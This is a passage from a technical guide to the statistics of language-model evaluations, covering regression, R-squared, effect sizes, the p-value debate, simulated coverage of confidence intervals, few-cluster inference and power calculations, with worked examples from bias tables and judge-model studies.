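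In logistic regression, if a model answers every item in a cell correctly, the best-fitting log-odds are infinite, and the software returns a huge coefficient with a huge standard error. Ranjan and colleagues declined to interpret the coefficient for one version of Gemma 3 because that model was almost always right on supplied words. A Bayesian prior or a penalty on extreme coefficients keeps such estimates finite. With two models and a separate indicator for every item, the estimated difference in log-odds between the models tends towards twice its true value, because each indicator is estimated from only two answers. A random effect for items largely avoids this problem.

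When the regression includes a random effect for items, the odds ratio compares two models on the same item, and it is usually further from 1 than the odds ratio computed from their overall percentages. To avoid confusion, analysts can use the fitted regression to predict each model's percentage over all items and report the difference in percentage points.

Many graders also give partial credit, which ordinal regression handles by extending the logistic equation to ranked grades. In *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) fitted an ordinal regression with a random intercept for each question. Their data came from three 2025 models that each answered 25 programming questions three times, with each answer graded as incorrect, partially correct or correct. The odds of a better grade were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1 (p = .16), and the three models did not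 differ significantly in the overall test (p = .27). Kuhn and Couch consider Miller's formulas correct but too narrow, because regressions of this kind already handle almost any scoring scheme and design.

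## Reporting R-squared, effect sizes and p-values

The ANOVA of the bias table gave F = 12.0 and p = .008 for category, which is evidence that the categories differ but doesn't measure the size of the difference. The raw gap between age and gender is 4 percentage points. Researchers often add a standardised measure, which expresses an effect as a share of the variation in scores or as a multiple of their standard deviation, so that readers can compare studies with different scales. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls effect sizes the most important outcome of empirical studies, partly because later researchers use them to combine results and choose sample sizes. But standardised measures depend heavily on how the analyst arranges the data. For the same 4-point gap, partial eta-squared, one such measure, is .80 if each row is an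 average and about .001 if each row is a single answer.

### R-squared with and without model terms

R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for. With SS for sum of squares:

R² = 1 − SS(residual) / SS(total)

For the bias table, the regression with model terms has R² = 1 − 8/1540 = .995. Without model terms, R² = 1 − 1508/1540 = .021.

The first figure gives no information about bias. The four models differ so much in their averages that model terms alone produce an R-squared of .974. If the three categories had identical averages and the residuals stayed the same, R-squared would be 1500/1508, which also rounds to .995. The statement "our regression explains 99.5% of the variance" is therefore not evidence of a bias effect.

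The second figure can mislead in the opposite direction by making the gap look inconsistent. It is low because differences between models make up most of the total variation.

Adding a term to a regression never lowers R-squared, even if the term is useless. Adjusted R-squared charges for each estimated coefficient, so it is better for comparing regressions of different sizes. With n scores and k coefficients, including the intercept:

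adjusted R² = 1 − [SS(residual) / (n − k)] / [SS(total) / (n − 1)]

This gives .990 with model terms and −.20 without them. A negative value means the category terms reduced the residual variation by less than unrelated terms would on average. It doesn't mean the categories are equal.

Within R-squared removes the model averages first and then asks how much of the remaining variation the other terms account for:

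within R² = 1 − SS(residual) / SS(around model averages) = 1 − 8/40 = .80

Within R-squared is the most useful of the three when a study compares conditions within models. Software for fixed-effects regressions often prints overall and within R-squared side by side, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

### Eta-squared, partial eta-squared and omega-squared

The other common measures assign a share of the variation to one factor. In the formulas below, df is the factor's degrees of freedom and MS is the mean square.

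| Measure | Formula | Category | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eta-squared | SS(factor) / SS(total) | .021 | .974 |
| Partial eta-squared | SS(factor) / [SS(factor) + SS(residual)] | .80 | .995 |
| Omega-squared | [SS(factor) − df × MS(residual)] / [SS(total) + MS(residual)] | .019 | .971 |

Eta-squared is useful for describing where the variation in a particular dataset lies. In a complete table, the shares for model, category and residual add up to 1. Its weakness is that a factor's share depends on the other factors. If the evaluator had tested four similar models, with averages of 25.5, 26.5, 27.5 and 28.5 and the same category effects and residuals, the models' sum of squares would fall from 1500 to 15, and eta-squared for category would rise from .021 to 32/55 = .58. The gap between age and gender would still be 4 points, with the same confidence interval.

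Partial eta-squared avoids this problem by leaving the models' sum of squares out of the denominator. It measures how large a factor is compared with the noise, and analysts can calculate it from a published F-test. But category's value of .80 doesn't mean that it accounts for 80% of the variation in scores. The partial values for category and model add up to 1.79, so they can't be shares of one total.

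Chance differences between category averages make eta-squared too high in small samples. Omega-squared corrects for this by subtracting the amount expected from noise. The correction is minor in the bias table because the residuals are so small. It matters more in *Moisture Preparation and Bending Performance of Metal Plate Connected C24 Spruce Members*, a 2026 engineering study with two or three specimens per cell. Its sums of squares give an eta-squared of .076, a partial eta-squared of .22 and an omega-squared of .048 for the type of metal connector. The study warns that omega-squared and partial eta-squared are not directly comparable, and that the correction can't remove confounding. In a bias evaluation, for example, the correction doesn't help if the age items happen to be longer than the gender items.

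Partial omega-squared for category is .65 by one common formula, well below the partial eta-squared of .80. Researchers disagree about which formula to use when a study measures the same subjects under every condition, as model evaluations do. *Competent and compassionate, but not leading*, a 2026 survey of how the German public sees nursing, gives this disagreement as a reason for reporting partial eta-squared despite its known upward bias.

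*partR2*, which describes software for dividing R-squared among predictors, explains that a predictor can account for much of the variation alone yet add little once a correlated predictor is in the regression. Larger language models tend to be newer, so if size added little to a regression that already included release date, that would not show that size is unimportant.

### Marginal and conditional R-squared

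The R-squared of a mixed model depends on whether its random effects count as explained. Shinichi Nakagawa and Holger Schielzeth proposed two versions, which *Using observation-level random effects to model overdispersion in count data in ecology* writes out in terms of variances:

marginal R² = V(fixed) / [V(fixed) + V(random) + V(residual)]

conditional R² = [V(fixed) + V(random)] / [V(fixed) + V(random) + V(residual)]

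If we fit the bias table with a random intercept for each model, V(fixed) is the variance of the category effects, 32/12 = 2.67. V(random) is (500 − 1.33) / 3 = 166.2, and V(residual) is 1.33. The marginal R-squared is .016 and the conditional R-squared is .992. As before, the conditional figure is high because the models differ, and only the marginal figure measures the share of variance explained by the categories alone.

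The original formulas cover only random intercepts. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* adapts them to effects that vary between models, which an analyst needs for claims about language models in general. When scores are 0 or 1, it isn't obvious what the residual variance of a logistic regression is. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* describes the subject as particularly contentious and notes that some of the alternatives can be negative. One convention uses π²/3 = 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient from generalized linear mixed-effects models revisited and expanded* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) extends the approach to further kinds of data. A paper should name the version it uses, because linear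 and logistic regressions on the same answers give figures on different scales.

### Cohen's d and the odds ratio

Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average 1 − average 2) / standard deviation

For two separate groups of equal size, the standard deviation is usually √[(SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2]. There are more choices for comparisons within models, and the three below all describe the 4-point gap between age and gender.

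| Standard deviation in the formula | Size in points | d |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers scored 0 or 1 | 44 | 0.09 |
| Model scores within a category | 12.9 | 0.31 |
| Gaps between age and gender, across models | 1.15 | 3.46 |

A d of 0.31 is easy to interpret: the gap is about a third of the typical spread between models. The 3.46, often written as d_z, measures how consistent the gap is from model to model. Lakens argues that some questions are inherently about change within an individual, and that an effect size that accounts for the correlation between measurements summarises those best. That is a reasonable argument for d_z when the question is how reliably a prompt changes a model's behaviour. But d_z is a poor measure of practical size, because a tiny gap that is nearly identical in every model produces a very large d_z. If a paper reports "d" without its denominator, readers can't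 tell which kind of d it is.

The odds ratio, which logistic regression produces, compares two chances, p₁ and p₂:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

The odds ratio for stereotyped answers on 29% of age items versus 25% of gender items is 1.23. Readers often take an odds ratio of 2 to mean "twice as likely". That is nearly true for rare events, such as a rise from 1% to 2%, but a rise from 50% to 67% also has an odds ratio of 2. Readers therefore need at least one of the underlying percentages alongside an odds ratio.

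Changing the scale can also change the shares of variation. Li (2026) criticises existing versions of R-squared for this in *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias*. In the bias table, converting the percentages to log-odds before the ANOVA lowers partial eta-squared for category slightly, from .80 to .77.

### How p-values follow the sample size

Suppose that a model answers 20,000 questions about one group and gets 50.5% right, and 20,000 about another group and gets 49.5% right. The correlation r between group and score is .01. Its t statistic is:

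t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of .01 and n = 40,000 answers, t is about 2.0 and p is .046, so the result is statistically significant. R-squared is .01² = .0001, or 0.01% of the variance. The same correlation can give a p-value anywhere from near 1 to near 0, depending on the number of answers.

| Answers | r | R-squared | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | .01 | .0001 | 0.2 | .84 |
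| 40,000 | .01 | .0001 | 2.0 | .046 |
| 160,000 | .01 | .0001 | 4.0 | .00006 |

A correlation of .50 over 16 answers has p = .049, and a correlation of .01 over 40,000 answers has nearly the same p-value, so a p-value alone does not show how large an effect is. Patra and Jha (2026) therefore recommend reporting the size of an effect and its range in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of statistical reform. The problem is acute for language models because an evaluator can collect another 100,000 answers far more easily than a psychologist can recruit another 100,000 people.

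Li points out that the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for choosing between regressions, also favours negligible improvements in large datasets. AIC adds a fixed penalty of 2 for each extra coefficient, while the reward for a better fit grows with the number of answers. With more than about 20,000 answers, AIC favours including a predictor with an R-squared of only .0001.

A real example comes from evaluations in which language models grade other models' answers. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models grade answers from the same five models. One benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn conversations, and each model answered each of them 10 times. The other, MindEval, has 50 simulated therapy sessions, with 5 runs each. For each answering model, an ANOVA tested whether the five judges gave different average scores. All ten tests had p < .001, so the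 p-values don't distinguish between them. The F statistics do vary, and an analyst can convert them:

partial eta-squared = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

| Answering model | Benchmark | F-test | Partial eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MT-Bench | F(4, 3196) = 638.2 | .444 |
| GPT-5.2 | MindEval | F(4, 996) = 200.1 | .446 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MT-Bench | F(4, 3196) = 659.2 | .452 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MindEval | F(4, 996) = 458.0 | .648 |

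The first F is more than three times the second, although the judge effect is equally large relative to the noise in both cases. The F values differ because MT-Bench has 800 graded answers and MindEval has 250, a ratio that is also just over three. For Gemini 3 Flash, the benchmark with the larger F has the smaller effect.

Equal values of partial eta-squared don't imply equal differences in points either. The standard deviation of the judges' average scores was about 0.97 points for Qwen, on a scale from 1 to 10, and 0.36 points for GPT-5.2, on a scale from 1 to 5. Noise was correspondingly lower for GPT-5.2.

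### When a low R-squared goes with an effect that matters

Individual answers scored 0 or 1 contain a lot of randomness that no regression can predict. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, even a regression that included every question's exact chance of success would have an R-squared of only (1/12) / (1/4) = 1/3.

Suppose that each of the twelve percentages in the bias table is the average of 1,500 answers. A regression on the 12 averages has an R-squared of .995, while the same regression on all 18,000 answers has an R-squared of .065. Partial eta-squared for category falls from .80 to .0014. The estimated gap is 4 points in both regressions, and F for category is similar, at 12 and about 13. Comparing R-squared between a paper that analysed averages and one that analysed individual answers is therefore meaningless.

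R-squared is even lower for rare harms. If a system wrongly rejects 2% of applicants from one group and 1% from another, R-squared is .0017, although the first group faces twice the risk. Among 100,000 applicants from that group, the higher rate means 1,000 more wrongful rejections.

Small effects also accumulate when the same people face many decisions. Suppose each decision favours members of one group 50% of the time and members of another 45% of the time. For a single decision, d is 0.10 and R-squared is .0025. Over 100 independent decisions per person, the randomness largely averages out while the 5-point gap remains. The standard deviation of a person's success rate falls from 50 points to 5, so d rises to 1.0 and R-squared to .20. Independence is a strong assumption, and if a person's outcomes correlate at .1 with one another, d rises only to 0.30. Whether harm accumulates in a real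 system depends on how often people encounter it and whether its errors repeat, which R-squared does not measure.

Zhu and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench illustrate the same arithmetic. Differences between judges made up 21% of the variance of individual scores, calculated from those estimates, but 96% of the variance of the benchmark average when a single judge graded one answer to each of the 80 questions. The share rose because averaging over questions reduced every other source of variation. About half the time, a randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did, and collecting more answers did not help.

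### Small, medium and large

Many papers label their effects small, medium or large using cut-offs that go back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who offered them as a fallback for researchers with no better standard. *Competent and compassionate, but not leading* lists the usual values as .01, .06 and .14 for partial eta-squared and 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 for d.

These labels work badly for language model evaluations. The partial eta-squared for the same 4-point gap is far above the threshold for "large" when computed from the table of averages, and well below the threshold for "small" when computed from the table of answers. With 0/1 scores, a gap between 50% and 40% has a d of 0.20, which just reaches the threshold for "small", but few developers would call it a small problem if their product worked for 50% of one group and 40% of another. A large effect would need a gap of about 37 points,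 such as 68.5% against 31.5%.

The effect size d for the doubled rate of wrongful rejection also depends on how it is calculated. It is 0.08 when calculated from the 0/1 scores, which is too small for a label. Researchers who combine studies often convert an odds ratio to d by multiplying its logarithm by √3/π, which treats the yes-or-no outcome as an underlying continuous scale split at a threshold. That method gives 0.39, more than halfway from small to medium.

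A better standard is the smallest effect that would matter in the application. Patra and Jha describe a school district that decides, before testing a reading app, that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. In *Moving to a World Beyond "p < 0.05"*, Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar (2019) also recommend setting this value before collecting data, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why an observed effect is meaningful. For a bias audit, the value might be the smallest difference in error rates that would change whether a company deploys the system.

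### Models whose answers barely vary

Because d is a difference divided by a standard deviation, it grows when answers vary less, even if the difference in points stays the same. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* reports that language models' responses often vary less than people's, which inflates both effect sizes and statistical power.

Suppose a new prompt raises the average rating a model gives on a five-point scale by 0.1. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the same change among people would have d = 0.1. If the model's repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 1.0, which is large by the conventional labels. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the effect then requires about 17 ratings per condition instead of 1,570.

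Variation was sometimes very low in the data from Zhu and colleagues. On MindEval, the standard deviation between Claude Sonnet 4.6's repeated sessions was about 0.04 points on a five-point scale, so a change of 0.1 points would be more than two standard deviations. On MT-Bench, the estimated variance between that model's repeated answers was zero, and a d based on it would be infinite. Averaging 25 independent repeats before calculating d also increases it, because the part of the standard deviation due to repeats shrinks to a fifth.

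Uniform answers and averaging can inflate a standardized effect size by shrinking its denominator. Analysts can limit this by choosing a denominator that doesn't depend on the model's sampling settings, such as the spread of human ratings or the spread of scores across models. They should also report the difference in points, which doesn't have this problem.

### The dispute over p-values

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a statement on p-values, its first on a specific matter of statistical practice. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) describes more than two dozen experts who agreed that p-values were widely misused but disagreed intensely about what to recommend. According to the statement, p-values can be useful, but researchers should not base a scientific conclusion or policy decision only on whether p falls below a threshold, and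 they should disclose every analysis they ran. The statement also describes a p-value near .05, taken alone, as weak evidence against the hypothesis of no effect.

Wasserstein and colleagues describe a proposal to report −log₂(p), which expresses how surprising a result is as a number of consecutive heads in coin tosses. A p-value of .05 is about as surprising as four heads in a row, and the p-value of .008 for category in the bias table is about as surprising as seven.

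The experts' commentaries published with the statement already disagreed. Kenneth Rothman titled his "Disengaging from statistical significance", while Yoav Benjamini, who helped develop the false discovery rate, titled his "It's not the p-values' fault". Three positions then developed.

One option is to drop the significance threshold. In 2019, Wasserstein and colleagues urged researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant", along with asterisks and other substitutes for it. They would keep p-values as continuous quantities, so that .049 and .051 count as practically the same result. They also object to using confidence intervals only to check whether they include zero.

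Others want a stricter threshold. Matthews (2026), reviewing the ten years since the statement, describes a 2018 proposal by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues to require p < .005 for claims of new discoveries. They estimated that such claims would be about twice as likely to replicate. Critics replied that .005 is as arbitrary as .05 and that researchers would need larger studies or would miss more real effects. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a given effect requires about 70% more data at .005 than at .05.

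The third position is that the existing methods are sound when researchers use them properly. The president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) convened a task force, whose members included Benjamini, because readers might have mistaken the 2019 editorial for official policy. *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) defends p-values and significance tests as important tools. It describes thresholds as helpful when someone has to act on a result, provided that the threshold reflects the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision.

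The debate remains unresolved. David Spiegelhalter, a former president of the Royal Statistical Society, told Matthews that he doubts the issue is very important, and Benjamin still uses .005 as a default. Published practice has hardly changed. According to research that Patra and Jha cite, in every year since 1998 between 94% and 98% of biomedical papers that report p-values have included at least one p-value of .05 or below. They also cite a comparison in psychology, in which the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary articles and in 44% of articles that journals had accepted before the results existed. This gap suggests that significance affects what gets published, and effects selected for significance tend to be overestimates.

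A stricter p-value threshold helps less in language model evaluation than in psychology, because a correlation of .01 reaches p < .005 with about 79,000 answers, and many evaluators can collect that many. The task force's argument is stronger when a decision must be made, such as whether to release a model, but the threshold then needs to apply to an effect large enough to matter. All three positions are compatible with reporting the estimate, its uncertainty and the exact p-value.

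The p-value in such a report must belong to the comparison in the sentence. The .008 from the F-test concerns all three bias categories together. For the gap between age and gender alone, t is 4 / 0.82 = 4.9 on 6 degrees of freedom, and p is .003, assuming that the analyst planned this comparison in advance. The worked result then reads:

"On this benchmark, the four models tested gave stereotyped answers 4.0 percentage points more often to age items than to gender items (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 6.0; d = 0.31, using the standard deviation of model scores within a category; p = .003)."

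## Simulation studies of false positives and confidence intervals

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals is accurate only if the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Researchers can't check this with real evaluation data, because nobody knows the true difference between two real models. In a simulation, they choose the true difference, generate artificial scores from it, apply the method and check the result against the difference they chose. They repeat this thousands of times and count the errors to get the error rate.

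When the true difference is zero, the share of results that are significant is the false positive rate, which should be 5% for a test at the .05 threshold. When there is a real difference, that share is the test's power. The coverage of 95% intervals is the share of them that contain the true value.

Simulated rates have sampling error too. With 2,000 runs, a rate of 5% has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point. With 30 runs, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is too large to tell a good method from a bad one.

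### Four equal models

Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 datasets in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and analysed each one in three ways. The Bonferroni correction required p < .05/6 for each of the six pairwise tests.

| Analysis | Runs with at least one false positive | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairwise tests, no correction | 19.2% | 0.9 points |
| Six pairwise tests, Bonferroni | 4.2% | 0.5 points |
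| Repeated-measures ANOVA | 5.2% | 0.5 points |

Six independent tests would give at least one false positive in 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5% of runs. These tests are correlated because comparisons such as A–B and A–C share model A's score. If A happens to do well, both differences grow, so false positives tend to occur in the same runs. The average number of false positives per run is still 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, but fewer runs contain any. An exact calculation for four equally noisy models gives 20.3%, which agrees with the simulation. For six models and 15 comparisons, the same calculation gives 37%, compared with 54% for independent tests.

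Mandujano Reyes links the overlap to the simulated correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels that correlation, so models with less similar scores would give about the same rate.

The simulation covers only the case in which all four models are equal. If one model were much worse than the other three, the ANOVA would nearly always be significant, as it should be. Uncorrected pairwise tests would then produce at least one false positive among the three equal models 12% of the time. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends correcting the pairwise tests even after a significant ANOVA.

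Another simulation compared Miller's clustered standard error with the ordinary one for a single model answering 250 clusters of related questions. The last column below is calculated from the ratio of the two, assuming the clustered standard error is correct.

| Share of variance between clusters (log-odds scale) | Questions per cluster | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
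|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8–16 | 1.4 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 8–16 | 1.6 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 8–24 | 2.1 | 65% |

Each ratio is an average of only 30 runs, but the runs differed little (their ratios ranged from 1.91 to 2.40 in the last row). On the reading test DROP, where Miller found a ratio of 3.05, the ordinary interval would cover the true value about 48% of the time.

### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent answers is approximately normally distributed. Benchmarks of difficult skills are often too small for this approximation because experts' time and long agent runs are expensive. For example, MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems.

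Bowyer and colleagues tested the interval on 80,000 artificial evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of answers for each accuracy at each of four sizes. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The table adds an exact calculation for the smaller sizes under the same assumptions.

| Questions | Chance of a score of 0% or 100% | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
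|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 77% |
| 30 | 6% | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 92.5% |

If all true accuracies are equally likely, then all numbers of correct answers from 0 to n on n questions are also equally likely, and the chance of a perfect or zero score is 2/(n + 1). In those cases the interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. The bootstrap fails in the same way because it resamples the observed answers, and resampling 20 correct answers always yields 20 correct answers.

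These are averages over all true accuracies, and coverage is lower for strong models. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will answer 100 out of 100 questions correctly 13% of the time. The interval misses the true accuracy in those cases, so coverage can be at most 87%.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by computing the standard error from each candidate value p of the true accuracy instead of from the observed score. It keeps every p for which

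(score − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n

For 20 correct answers out of 20, this becomes 1 − p ≤ 0.192p, so p is at least 0.84 and the interval runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior in which all accuracies are equally likely, updates it with the answers, and gives an interval from 84% to 99.9%. Both intervals had close to the intended coverage at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

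The Bayesian interval had an advantage because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same prior that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues tried mismatched priors, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual interval's. The Wilson interval did about as well without using a prior, so the case against the usual interval doesn't depend on accepting Bayesian methods.

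The advice is harder to apply to clustered questions. In that simulation, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every dataset size, and Miller's clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. But the simulated questions were very strongly correlated within clusters. The simulation's design implies an average correlation of about 0.6, close to the 0.74 that Qiu found for GSM-Symbolic and far above the 0.03 typical of SWE-bench repositories. The shortfall in coverage should be smaller where questions in a cluster are weakly correlated.

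Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no sample size above which the usual interval is safe, because that threshold depends on the true accuracy, the clustering and the metric, and because their alternative intervals perform no worse on large benchmarks.

### Borrowing information from other questions and models

When a task supplies very few answers, related tasks can help to estimate its accuracy. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. It fits hierarchical Bayesian regressions, which estimate all tasks together and pull each estimate towards the overall average. In a simplified form:

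estimate = overall average + w × (task's score − overall average)

w = V(between tasks) / [V(between tasks) + V(single answers) / n]

Suppose that tasks average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a model gets all 5 questions right on one of them. The variance of a single answer is about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the weight w on the observed score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.042) = 0.19 and the estimate is 76%. With 100 correct answers out of 100, w is 0.83 and the estimate is 95%.

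This protects against overreacting to five lucky answers, but w depends on how much tasks differ, and with few tasks the prior largely determines the estimate of that variation. In one worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The prior for the standard deviation between the two domains had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but the thousands of answers outweighed it. With 10 answers per domain and a standard deviation of 0.1, w would be about 0.02, and the analysis would give both domains nearly the same accuracy. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to check that it produces plausible scores.

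Their rule declares two models equivalent when one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe. If model A gets 5 of 10 questions right, its interval is roughly 23% to 77%. If model B gets 700 of 1,000 right, its interval is 67% to 73%. B's interval lies inside A's, yet the scores differ by 20 points and A answered too few questions to support any conclusion. An equivalence test avoids this error by requiring the interval for the difference in scores to fall within a margin fixed in advance.

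The examples in *HiBayES* use real scores, whose true values are unknown, so they can't establish coverage. In a simulation in their NIST report, Keller and colleagues compared simple averages with generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which extend mixed models to outcomes such as right or wrong. When its assumptions fitted the simulated data, the GLMM estimated generalised accuracy correctly and with narrower intervals.

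NIST then applied both methods to 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracies but different intervals. The ordinary interval around a simple average was too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy. For generalised accuracy, the GLMM gave narrower intervals than averaging several answers per question.

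The extra precision comes from added assumptions. A GLMM of this type usually assumes that question difficulties follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, which simple averages don't require. An evaluator can partly check this assumption from the estimated difficulties. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, so using a single normal distribution for all three subjects is a simplification. The accuracy of the narrower intervals depends on how well that distribution fits the actual difficulties.

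An evaluator can also use a GLMM to decide whether to add questions or collect repeated answers to the same questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, so adding questions would improve precision more there. Answers to the same question varied more on the argument task, so repeated answers would help more there.

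### Few models as clusters

When a claim is about language models in general, each model's answers form a cluster, so most studies have few clusters because they test few models. Economists have studied this problem for decades, with US states or firms as the clusters. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) and Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) counted how often tests with clustered standard errors and the usual cut-off of 1.96 gave false positives.

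| Clusters | Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan | Cameron, Gelbach and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3% | – |
| 30 | – | 6.8% |
| 20 | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 11.5% | – |
| 5 | – | 20.8% |

*GYROval* gives a false positive rate of 8% to 12% for panels of 11 to 20 models, which fits the simulations by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller. Simulations by Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan suggest a lower rate of 6% to 8%. The rate is higher when clusters differ in size. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller found a rate of 18.3% with ten clusters, half of them five times as large as the rest. The rate may also be higher for panels in which some models answered only part of the benchmark.

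Part of the excess comes from the cut-off of 1.96, which is too low for so few clusters. With five clusters, the correct cut-off under normality is 2.78, and using 1.96 gives 12% false positives even if nothing else is wrong. A regression also fits its own data too closely, which makes the residuals and the standard error computed from them too small.

The simplest correction is to take the cut-off from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus one. Another, the cluster jackknife, recomputes the estimate leaving out one cluster at a time and bases the standard error on how much the estimate changes. In simulations by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, a correction equivalent to the jackknife lowered the false positive rate from 20.8% to 13.8% with five clusters and from 11.8% to 9.2% with ten.

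With twenty clusters, the rate fell from 8.1% to 7.0%. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) conclude in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that jackknife standard errors typically give the most reliable tests, although these tests sometimes reject too rarely.

For most regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which builds a simulation out of the study's own data:

1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest set to zero.
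2. For each model, either keep all its residuals or reverse all their signs, at random, and add them back to the predictions. This creates a dataset in which the true effect is zero.
3. Refit the full regression and record its t statistic.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

With five models there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose the signs, but mirror-image choices give the same result, so only 16 results are distinct. The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/16 = .0625, however large the effect. With six models, the minimum is 1/32 = .031.

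The total number of models can also be misleading. If a panel of 12 contains only two reasoning models, a comparison of reasoning models with the rest depends mostly on those two. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) describes how standard clustered tests reject far too often, and the usual wild cluster bootstrap far too rarely, when few clusters have the property under study. In *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026), the normal cut-off rejected too often in all three simulated designs, which had yes-or-no predictors, skewed errors, or both. In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, the economist James MacKinnon (2025) offers no minimum number of clusters, because the number needed depends on other features of the data.

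Comparisons within models are easier. If every model answers under both conditions, the t-test on one effect per model already uses the right cut-off and mainly requires the models to be independent.

### Omitted random slopes

A regression with a random intercept but no random slope has a different problem, which adding models does not fix. In the earlier example with 1,000 items in each of two categories, the false positive rate was 42% with five models and would be the same with fifty. The reported and correct standard errors both shrink with the square root of the number of models, so the reported one stays too small by the same factor.

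The required slope is easy to overlook when a study compares groups of models. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a protective prompt works better in open-weight models than in closed ones. Barr shows that the regression needs a random slope for the prompt, because each model answers both with and without the prompt. Without that slope, chance differences in how individual models respond to the prompt can look like a difference between the groups. The regression can't include random slopes for openness or for its interaction with the prompt, because no model is both open and closed.

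Such omissions can change published conclusions. *Using Multilevel Mediation Model to Measure the Contribution of Beliefs*, a psychology study of how people judge their own learning, gives the lack of random slopes in earlier work as one important reason its results differ from that work.

Including every slope adds many parameters. According to *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of random effects. Separate random effects for nine bias categories have 9 variances and 36 correlations, and eight models are too few to estimate these 45 parameters. Dropping the correlations leaves nine variances, which is still a lot for eight models.

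### Power and the smallest detectable difference

Controlling false positives is of little use if the study is too small to detect a real difference. For a test at the .05 threshold with 80% power:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The estimated difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate falls below this threshold half the time, so power is 50%. If the true difference is 0.84 standard errors larger, power is 80%, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time.

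In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of small open models on 1,497 shared questions, the paired standard error was 1.28 points. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.28 = 3.6 points. A Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons replaces 1.96 with 2.94, which raises the smallest detectable difference to 4.8 points. Detecting smaller differences with the same noise per question requires many more questions.

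| True difference | Questions needed for 80% power (one comparison) |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 770 |
| 3 points | 2,100 |
| 2 points | 4,800 |
| 1 point | 19,200 |

Those questions come from MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 in total. Even the full benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more between models like these.

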